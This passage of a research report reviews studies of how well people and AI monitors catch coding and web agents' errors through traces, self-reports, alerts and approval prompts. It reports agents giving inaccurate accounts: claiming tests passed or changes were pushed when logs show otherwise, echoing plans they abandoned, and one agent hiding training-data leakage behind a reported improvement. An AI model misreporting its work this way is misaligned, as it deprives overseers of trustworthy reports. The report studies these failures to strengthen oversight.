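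Half of the cases with alerts had faulty ones, far more than any hospital would tolerate, and mistakes in the simulation hurt nobody. Lyell and colleagues warn against reading their results as the true rate of such errors in clinics. Researchers can apply the study's design to agents more readily than its numbers. A newer trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians who receive erroneous advice from a language model with physicians who receive error-free advice. That comparison can measure how much the errors impair diagnostic reasoning. To learn whether physicians would do better without the model, researchers also need a group that works alone.

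### A coding agent with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a seeded-error trial with a coding agent. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who commonly judged an agent's work by its visible result. One said they did not look at much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". The team therefore planted some defects that caused a visible failure and some that didn't.

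In the main study, 36 people who knew Python built six short functions with an agent that edited the code directly. Each function had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect but still passed the checks. In the remaining two, it contained a visible defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, and saw their first-round results before starting the second.

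They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the team had a usable outcome, or 39%. In one task, the agent had to work out how much members owed, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each defect:

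| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two defects without passing through all of these stages. The largest drop comes after the first row, where people were active but their checks were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In four, a participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it. These problems need different remedies, but a record of final outcomes alone would not distinguish them.

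Skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success.

### Why confidence is a poor measure

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent defect. Average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.5 on each of the six tasks, while the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%. A company that surveyed these programmers would have concluded that supervision was working well even on the task where 11 of the 12 missed the defect.

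In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern among 86 programmers. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program if some condition is false. Participants judged whether assertions written by a language model were correct. They were right for 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, whether or not their judgement was right.

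Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 16 participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. The rating was useful only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, because people who generally rated their checking highly did not check more than others.

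Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Anyone who found a defect then spent time repairing it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough to catch the missed defects. Kaufman and colleagues' participants only had to give a verdict, and the gap was much smaller. They took an average of 123 seconds when they spotted an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Experimenters should therefore record when the person first notices the problem as well as when they finish.

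Detection and correction rates can also differ for good reasons. Reviewers in the study by Dong and colleagues disagreed with 44% of the planted ratings but revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases. They had already rated each video before seeing the AI's version, so a reviewer who rejected a wrong rating often had nothing to change. But if an agent has already queued a deletion, a reviewer who disagrees and does nothing lets the deletion go ahead.

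### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Several participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said a failure had made them check later work more closely. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. This could mean that a single success is enough to make people complacent again after a failure.

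The evidence for that is thin. The eleven tasks came from six people, and even if all eleven were independent, a result of 1 in 11 would be compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 41%. The difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.046), though it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. In a simpler comparison, participants caught silent defects about equally often before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

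Participants caught the defect in 15 of the other 36 silent-defect tasks, or 42%. If the alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 42% instead of falling to 9%. Perhaps people find a success especially reassuring after a failure, but six unusual participants could also produce this result. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and recommend larger studies that directly vary the timing of the warning.

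The tasks were also short, artificial exercises, and one participant said they felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. This could make people look worse at catching mistakes than they are at work. The agent produced defective code in four of the six tasks, which could make them look better. Because nobody wrote the same functions without the agent, we can't tell from the 39% catch rate whether using it led to more defects than programming by hand.

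### Better judgement or more suspicion

The catch rate in this study rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant, having failed a task they had felt confident about, explained that "there might be a trap in the questions". People who suspect a trap will catch more errors, but they may also reject more correct work. Dissanayake and colleagues report no false-stop rate, so we can't tell from their results how much of the rise came from suspicion. Participants did show some sign of better judgement. In the second round they recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 tasks where they had exposed it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first.

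Signal detection theory measures how well an overseer distinguishes wrong actions from right ones separately from how readily they reject actions. It assumes that every action arouses some suspicion in the overseer, that wrong actions arouse more on average, and that the overseer rejects any action that arouses more than a certain amount. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity (d′) as how different flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion (c) as where the overseer sets the threshold for rejecting work. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also recommends separating the two in studies of people who make decisions with AI.

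The formulas are

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-stop rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. A person who catches 40% of wrong actions and stops 10% of correct ones has a sensitivity of −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.03. A lower c means the person needs less evidence to stop an action.

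Suppose three groups each check 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| False-stop rate | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Wrong actions caught | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct actions stopped | 95 | 209 | 95 |

Group B catches 50% more errors than Group A, but those ten extra catches come with 114 extra false stops. Group B is more suspicious but no better at telling right actions from wrong ones. Group C catches as many errors as Group B without the extra false stops, so its judgement is better.

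More suspicion can still be worthwhile. Group B's decisions lead to less total harm than Group A's if a missed error does more than 11.4 times as much harm as a false stop, which is plausible for deleted databases but not for badly named files. However, a company could get the same result by telling staff to be stricter, without building a new trace.

Programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues caught 49% of incorrect assertions, while reviewers in the study by Dong and colleagues had a catch rate of 44%. But the programmers also rejected 26% of the correct assertions, while the reviewers had a false-alarm rate of only 10%. Sensitivity was therefore about 0.6 for the programmers and 1.1 for the reviewers, which reverses the order suggested by the catch rates alone. The tasks were too different, however, to rank the two groups.

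Chen and colleagues used language models as overseers. In the most susceptible model, a more detailed trace increased the rejection rate for correct answers from 58% to 96%. A model that rejects that much correct work would be useless as a filter, however many errors it caught.

Small samples cause a technical problem. Someone who catches all four of the errors they see has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds half a catch and one trial:

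corrected rate = (catches + 0.5) ÷ (errors shown + 1)

This correction turns four out of four into 90%, and it also applies to false stops. With so few errors per person, the result still depends heavily on the correction, so d′ is more reliable for groups than for individuals.

### How many errors a trial needs

Suppose the company hopes that the new trace will raise the catch rate from 40% to 60%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists. The number of seeded errors it needs in each group is approximately

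n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The result is about 95, and slightly different versions of the formula give up to 100. Smaller improvements need far more. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385 errors per group.

These figures assume that every trial is independent, as if each person saw only one seeded error. Several errors shown to the same person provide less information, because a careful person tends to catch most of them and a careless one tends to miss most. If each person sees m errors, the required number of trials grows by a factor of

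1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.2, the company would need:

| Seeded errors per person | People per group | Seeded-error trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 57 | 114 |
| 5 | 35 | 175 |
| 10 | 27 | 270 |

Showing each person more errors reduces the number of people you need to recruit, but with diminishing returns. It also makes the trial longer, and Kaufman and colleagues limited theirs to ten items because people in a pilot lost attention after that.

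The company can recruit fewer participants by having each person use both traces, in random order, and comparing that person's results across the two. Lyell and colleagues did this with their alert conditions, and calculated that 120 students would be enough to detect a difference of 25 percentage points. They also lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 because they were testing five hypotheses, which made a false positive more likely. In the company's trial, the stricter threshold would raise the number of independent errors needed per group from 95 to about 141.

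The sample size for false stops needs a separate calculation. Detecting a rise in the false-stop rate from 10% to 22% takes about 143 correct actions per group. A trial with a realistic error rate will include far more, though results from the same person are again not independent.

The mistakes used in a test are a sample, just as the participants are. Dissanayake and colleagues used six silent defects, and participants caught one of them nine times out of twelve and another once out of twelve. A different six could have produced a very different average, however many programmers took part. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) had a similar problem when it compared AI code reviewers on eight cases with planted defects. The apparent result disappeared once the analysis treated repeated findings from the same case as related. In a simple test that counts which reviewer did better on each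 case, five wins and no losses gives p = 0.0625, so the smallest result that is significant at the 0.05 level is six wins and no losses. The company should therefore plant many different mistakes and give each participant a random selection. If a hundred people all look for the missing "budget-old", the test can show only how well people notice that one deletion.

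## How to test whether traces, explanations and reports reduce harm

A transparency feature can fail because it omits or misstates the action that caused harm, or because people overlook the action even when it is shown clearly. Evaluators should therefore check whether the content is complete and accurate before they test whether showing it to people changes how many errors get through. If they run only the second test and find no effect, they won't know whether to fix the content or its presentation.

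Let v be the share of wrong actions for which the display contains the evidence a person would need. Let s be the share of those that people catch, and u the share they catch when the evidence is missing, for example because they open the folder themselves. Then

catch rate = v·s + (1 − v)·u

The table applies this to four invented displays for the agent that tidies shared folders.

| Display | Evidence shown (v) | Caught when shown (s) | Caught when not shown (u) | Catch rate |
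|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short self-report | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Self-report with fuller content | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-report with a better layout | 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Complete log | 100% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

The complete log contains all the evidence but has the lowest catch rate, because people miss most of what is in it.

### How much of the work a self-report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents did with what they told their users. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The software kept its own log of the agents' 355,942 tool calls.

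The researchers split each self-report into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They then calculated

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

This measures gaps in a report. An agent omission error, by contrast, is a gap in the work.

Suppose the agent takes ten actions in the shared folder. It lists the files, opens three, moves three, writes an index, deletes "budget-old" and sends the email.

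| Self-report | Actions matched | Omission | Mentions the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I sorted the files, wrote an index and emailed the team" | 3 | 70% | No |
| "I deleted budget-old, wrote an index and emailed the team" | 3 | 70% | Yes |
| A list of every action except the deletion | 9 | 10% | No |

The two short reports omit the same amount, but the person would learn about the lost file from only one. The long list omits far less than either, but it may be the most misleading because it looks complete.

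Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable log and self-report, average omission was 90.6%. The reports referred to about one action in eleven.

Much of this is harmless summarising. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even an honest four-claim report on such a session must have an omission rate of at least 93%. Few developers want to read about every file the agent opened, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

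They also measured how much of the log a language model could recover from the self-report alone. The model listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored its list with F1, which is high only if the list is both accurate and complete. The average was 0.20 out of 1. Length limits this score too. A model that listed only four of 59 actions, all correctly, would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13, and the median in the study was 0.14.

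Evaluators can make omission more useful by calculating it only for actions that could do serious harm. In the SWE-chat logs, 1,148 actions (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. These actions are so rare that leaving them all out of a report would barely change its overall omission. In the folder example, only the deletion and the email are hard to reverse. The first report in the table leaves out one of them, and the second includes both.

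The overall omission rate was also a poor warning sign, because it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written.

### Reports that resemble the plan

A self-report can also describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated the fraction of the reported actions that appeared, in the same order, in the agent's stated plan, and subtracted the fraction that appeared in the same order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them. If it reports all three steps, all three appear in the plan and two appear in the log, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or about +0.33.

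The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports in general were no closer to the plan than to the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (rank correlation 0.55). A reader checking whether the agent kept to its plan may therefore get the least help from the self-report when the agent did not.

The measure is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contain only a few claims. It covers only the order of actions, so it cannot show that the agent misreported the result. Departing from the plan also did not indicate bad work, since it had no detectable relationship with whether developers later changed the agent's code.

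### Whether the claims are true

One false claim in a short report can do more harm than fifty omissions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure false claims automatically. They used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command, and a language model to judge whether the log supported the rest. To check the model, they judged 99 of those remaining claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

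| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand check: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand check: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the hand check agreed on 55 claims, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.185. Most of the disagreements favoured the agent. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that failed the hand check, so it missed 59% of the unsupported claims.

Based on the model's verdicts, an estimated 35.3% of claims in the whole collection are unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat this as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The hand check found 64% of 99 claims unsupported, but that rate does not apply to all self-reports either, because the researchers drew those claims from the ones the rules could not settle and spread them across the model's different verdicts.

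The examples are more informative than the rate. One agent reported that all tests passed. They might well have passed if the agent had run them, but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its last command only checked their status.

Evaluators therefore need to check claims about results separately from claims about actions. They can verify "I edited the file" by finding the edit in the log. To verify "all tests pass", they have to find a command that ran the tests and read its output. If they use a language model to check many claims, they should first compare its verdicts with their own on a sample, as this study did.

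### Choices that users never hear about

A report can be true and still omit an important choice. Suppose the instructions require a program to accept only exact matches as correct answers, but the agent changes it to accept answers with a similar meaning. If no existing test covers the difference, the agent can truthfully report that all tests pass even though the program doesn't follow the instructions.

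Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark of such cases called AgentMonBench. It tests whether language models can act as monitors, meaning systems that find choices a user should check and point to the evidence. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- SpecGAP deletes requirements from the description of a software project. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers.
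- SilentSwap changes five documented behaviours in a program without causing any existing test to fail. The monitor has to find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses SWE-chat sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection, and has to identify the decision.

FeedbackTrace is the closest to everyday delegation. In one illustration, an agent's cleanup step risks deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. When eight models read the raw traces, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions.

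The researchers then used software to reorganise the traces, grouping each request with the agent's actions and responses and sorting these groups by task. All eight models did better with the reorganised traces, finding correct evidence in 37% to 61% of sessions. Models also seemed to do worse on longer sessions. For three models examined more closely, the average with raw traces fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

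These figures cover only sessions that contained a decision worth raising. In another test, the three models had to distinguish 50 such sessions from 50 that needed no alert.

| Model | Needed alerts raised, raw trace | Needed alerts raised, reorganised | False alarms, raw trace | False alarms, reorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
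| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna seems best at detecting problems, but it raised an alert about almost every session. The reorganised trace helped GLM-5.3 most, raising its detection rate and more than halving its false alarms. Even so, if only 50 of 1,000 real sessions contained a decision worth raising, GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 27 of them and also flag 152 that needed no attention, at the rates in the table. Only about one alert in seven would be justified, and users might soon stop reading the alerts.

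AgentMonBench does not measure how often agents leave such choices unmentioned, because its gaps were either created for the benchmark or came from sessions selected for having one. It also provides no evidence on whether an alert changes what a person does.

Sun and colleagues examined how the agent itself responded to the reorganised evidence by running OpenAI's Codex on five research tasks, once with a review procedure based on that evidence and once without. In one task, the agent without the review replaced the original model, which scored 71.7%, with one that scored 75.0%, and reported the improvement. It did not report that eight of the extra training examples came from the data used for scoring, which can inflate the result. With the review, the agent found the problem, told the user and kept the original model. The researchers built all five tasks around known failures and ran each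 version only once, so the results show that a review can reveal a hidden choice but not how reliably it does so.

### Magentic-UI: three studies of one trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested whether people can find an agent's errors by reading its trace. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. The system shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two, so there were 28 participants in total.

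The opening study examined the existing display. Participants gave the agent three tasks at once: order a pizza, list the tuna appetiser recipes on a website, and compare the prices of aquarium tickets. They could correct the agent or try again. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 price comparisons.

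In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart held only two. Reading the trace more carefully would not have helped, because the trace was wrong. In most of the failed recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to a section whose heading was visible on the page, so a record of its actions would have no entry for that section.

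Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked mainly the final result. The researchers therefore designed three summaries:

- A flowchart showed the main steps in order.
- A cited text explained the answer, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and listed the assumptions it had made.

Participants in the next study used these summaries to judge whether finished answers were correct.

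| Summary | Right judgement on wrong answers | Right judgement on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also spent over two minutes longer on it than on the others. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 right judgements out of 23, a difference of six between the best summary and the worst.

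The participants' reasons are more useful than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake. It may show that the agent found the right website, opened the price page and added up the ticket prices, but not that it read the wrong price.

### A faster search with the same number of misses

In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new design. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser.

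The study reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| | Ordinary trace | New design | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people correctly identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
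| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

People found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. Working back from the study's published averages shows where the two extra ones came from:

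| | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The catch rate was 54% with both designs. The new design's small advantage in accuracy came entirely from fewer false rejections, which saves some needless work but doesn't reduce the errors that get through.

One likely reason is that the new design repeated the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have increased people's confidence. Access to a browser may also have narrowed the difference between the designs, because many participants redid the task themselves instead of relying on the display.

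Participants judged work that the agent had already finished, so the study does not test whether people can stop a wrong action in time.

### What twelve participants can show

A small study can show that a problem exists. One participant who believed a false cart count in a trace is enough to show that traces can mislead readers. Listening to twelve people explain their decisions aloud can also suggest why a display fails, which may not be clear from a large trial that records only right and wrong answers.

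A study with twelve participants is too small to show that the new design leaves accuracy unchanged. With 24 wrong answers per design, a difference of zero has a margin of error of about plus or minus 28 percentage points, even if every judgement were independent. The true catch rate with the new design could plausibly be 20 points higher or lower than with the ordinary trace. The study's 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, or from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 seeded errors per group.

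The other two findings are also uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and that comparison involves only 11 missed errors with each design. The rise is a good reason to measure confidence in a larger trial, but it doesn't yet show that every checklist makes people overconfident.

### Explaining how an adviser works

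*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested two kinds of explanation with Caskade, an automated adviser for steering ships. Caskade recommended turning left or right to avoid a collision, and the participant chose the turn. Because Caskade only gave advice, the experiments can show how explanations affect people's judgement of a recommendation, but not whether people would notice and stop an agent's action in time.

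In the first experiment, 72 psychology students each worked through 40 scenarios. Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of them and was wrong in four. The students learned beforehand that Caskade took account of the rules for avoiding collisions, which normally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier study, in which Caskade ignored those rules.

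Students followed the adviser's turns 72% of the time, compared with 66% in the earlier study. They followed its wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85%. If the explanation caused both differences, it made people more likely to accept good advice and to reject bad advice, which is what a transparency feature should do.

The evidence that it did is weak. The experiment had no control group, and the researchers had changed the adviser's algorithm as well as the explanation. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to advice on left turns, which students followed 61% of the time, up from 48% in the earlier study, but elsewhere it gives the earlier figure as 63%, in which case there was no improvement. It also states both that the students steered more safely than in the earlier study and that they did not.

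The second experiment had a control group. Half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage, and the other half did not. This time Caskade was wrong on 8 of the 32 turns.

| | With confidence ratings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice to turn | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong advice to turn | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Average distance between ships, when the advice was correct | 50.0 pixels | 47.8 pixels |

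None of these differences was statistically significant. Students with the ratings followed wrong advice 9.3 percentage points more often (p = 0.27), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points less often to 26 points more often. The ratings could have made students worse at rejecting bad advice or helped them a little.

The ratings gave students little basis for deciding which recommendations to reject. On the hardest trials, Caskade displayed a confidence of 65% to 69% and was right 7 times out of 12. On the easiest, it displayed 75% to 80% and was right every time, so the ratings made the hard and easy cases look more alike than they were. Lower ratings marked the group with more errors but didn't identify which recommendations in it were wrong. Even a student who understood the ratings perfectly would have had no reason to reject any recommendation without better information,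 because every rating put the recommendation at least 65% likely to be right.

### Positive results from human-autonomy teams

Research on human-autonomy teams, in which people work alongside automated systems, is more favourable to transparency. Pharmer and colleagues cite two literature reviews that found it generally helpful, and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens in which it improved accuracy and speed. The meta-analysis covered automation failures as well as normal operation. Pharmer and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion, so its size is unclear from their account. They also cite earlier studies in which confidence displays helped, including studies of driving, aircraft icing and unmanned vehicle control.

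Better team performance does not necessarily mean that people catch more errors. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on automation, and that alone can improve results. Suppose a system chooses between two options and is right with probability r, and people follow it with probability q whether or not it is right. If they take the other option whenever they reject its choice, then

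share of correct decisions = q·r + (1 − q)·(1 − r)

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and an explanation persuades people to follow it in 80% of cases instead of 60%. The share of correct decisions rises from 58% to 74% because the system is usually right, but the share of the system's errors that people reject falls from 40% to 20%.

This may be a good trade-off for an adviser whose mistakes are small and equally harmful, but it is a bad one for an agent whose rare mistakes include deleting databases. This is another reason to report decisions about correct and incorrect outputs separately, as both ship experiments did.

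### A positive result with coding agents

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit with an agent that acts. The researchers first interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. These users doubted the agents' summaries because they described actions without evidence that the agent had taken them. The users also found that logs showed symptoms, such as a failed command, but not which earlier step had caused the failure.

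The researchers then built VibeTrace, which works as follows:

1. The software records the agent's activity as it works, including its plans, searches, edits and commands.
2. It displays these as a structured trace, so that a user can start with an overview and open individual steps.
3. The trace shows how steps depend on one another, so the user can follow a failure back to its source.
4. The user can return to an earlier step, correct it and let the agent continue from there, without losing the work that came before.
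5. The system turns successful corrections into written instructions that the agent can reuse.

In a controlled user study, people worked faster and more accurately with VibeTrace than with conventional logs. They were better at understanding what the agent had done and diagnosing its errors.

Diagnosing an error means working out what went wrong and where, which differs from the task in the last Magentic-UI study. A person can be good at diagnosis and still never investigate a silent error, because nothing prompts them to. The result is good evidence that a structured trace helps people investigate a failure, but weaker evidence that it would alert them to a deleted file in a folder that otherwise looks tidy.

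VibeTrace's reusable instructions also improved the agent itself, raising the share of standard coding problems it solved from 65% to 68% and cutting its costs by 15.5%. This could reduce harm by preventing errors, but it doesn't help people catch the errors that remain. An evaluator who compared only the final code would credit the display with preventing errors as well as helping people catch them.

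### What separates the helpful displays from the others

The studies differ in too many ways for a firm answer, but several features of the display, the task and the error could explain the pattern.

The source of a display's information is probably its most important feature. VibeTrace bases its display on recorded actions because users did not trust the agents' summaries. The checklist in the last Magentic-UI study copied the agent's claims, including the false ones. A display can expose a false claim only if it draws on something other than that claim, such as the contents of the shopping cart.

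A display also has to help people judge the particular case. Caskade's confidence ratings were informative about a group of recommendations but did not show which one was wrong. Magentic-UI's list of assumptions was more specific, and two participants in the study of the three summaries used it to find errors. For example, if the agent assumed that a family lives outside the state, a reader can see at once whether that is true.

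The person's task also matters, because investigating a visible failure is easier than deciding whether a plausible result is wrong. In the Magentic-UI studies, people had to judge answers that looked finished, and a reasonable process reassured them. The coding trial with silent defects, described earlier, found a similar problem when people relied on visible results.

Some errors never appear in a trace. For example, a trace can show the wrong price an agent used, but not the better source it never opened. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for displays that showed what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One participant said they could check certain facts but not whether the search was complete.

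Finally, the result depends on the baseline and the measure. A new display is more likely to look helpful when compared with a long, unstructured log than with a trace that already has summaries and linked screenshots. It is also more likely to look helpful if the system is reliable and the study measures users' overall accuracy, because users score higher when they trust a reliable system more.

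### Designing a trial that can tell these explanations apart

A company testing displays for its folder agent could plant three kinds of error:

| Kind of error | What the agent did | What the self-report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Deleted "budget-old" | "Deleted budget-old" |
| Omitted | Deleted "budget-old" | Nothing about the file |
| Misreported | Deleted "budget-old" | "Moved budget-old to the archive" |

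It could then randomly assign people to see the self-report alone, with a raw log, or with a structured trace built from the log. If the structured trace helps only with disclosed errors, its layout is directing people's attention, but they are not using the trace to check the agent's claims. If it also helps with omitted and misreported errors, people are comparing the self-report with the trace. If nobody catches the misreported errors, the software may have to flag contradictions between the self-report and the log.

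Everyone should see recordings of the same runs, so that differences in the agent's behaviour cannot affect the results. The evaluation of PISTA, a spreadsheet agent, similarly controlled for the agent's capability. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that 16 people used both the full system and an equally capable baseline that simply made its changes and summarised them. But the two systems differed both in what users could see and in how they could steer the agent. To separate these effects, the company would need another group that sees the structured trace and can also use it to redirect the agent.

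The company should also let participants open the real folder, and record whether they do. If a new display makes people more confident, as the checklist in Magentic-UI seemed to, they may stop checking the folder. That would lower u in the formula at the start of this section, the share of errors people catch when the display lacks the evidence. Suppose the display contains the evidence for 80% of errors and people catch 60% of those. If they also catch 40% of the rest by opening the folder, the catch rate is 56%. If they stop opening it because of the display, the rate falls to 48%, and all the additional misses are errors the display does not show.

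## How to test approval prompts, plan previews and stop controls

A trace that clearly shows a wrong action prevents no harm unless the person reading it can intervene. Approval prompts, plan previews and stop controls let people intervene at different points in a task. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screens, describes the purpose of each. A plan preview shows the intended steps before anything consequential happens. An approval prompt requires a person's confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. A stop control, such as pause or takeover, lets a person correct the agent before it goes further. Each feature needs separate measures of its success and its drawbacks.

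| Feature | What it should prevent | Main measure | Costs to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | The agent carrying out a bad plan | Share of errors removed before execution | Correct steps that people delete, reading time |
| Approval prompt | A wrong action taking effect | Share of wrong actions approved | Correct actions rejected, number of prompts |
| Stop control | Further harm after someone notices a problem | Time from the command until the agent halts | Tasks ended needlessly, half-finished work |

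*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on approvals, keeps benefit and cost apart by reporting two rates:

- overreach-blocking rate = overreaching actions blocked ÷ all overreaching actions
- required-completion rate = required actions carried out ÷ all required actions

It also counts the prompts people saw and the time they spent on them, including any time spent writing rules in advance.

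### Errors removed from a plan

A preview removes an error only if the plan reveals it, the person corrects it, and the agent follows the corrected plan. Let g be the share of wrong actions that the plan reveals, h the share of those that people correct, and k the share of corrections that the agent follows. Then

errors removed before execution = g × h × k

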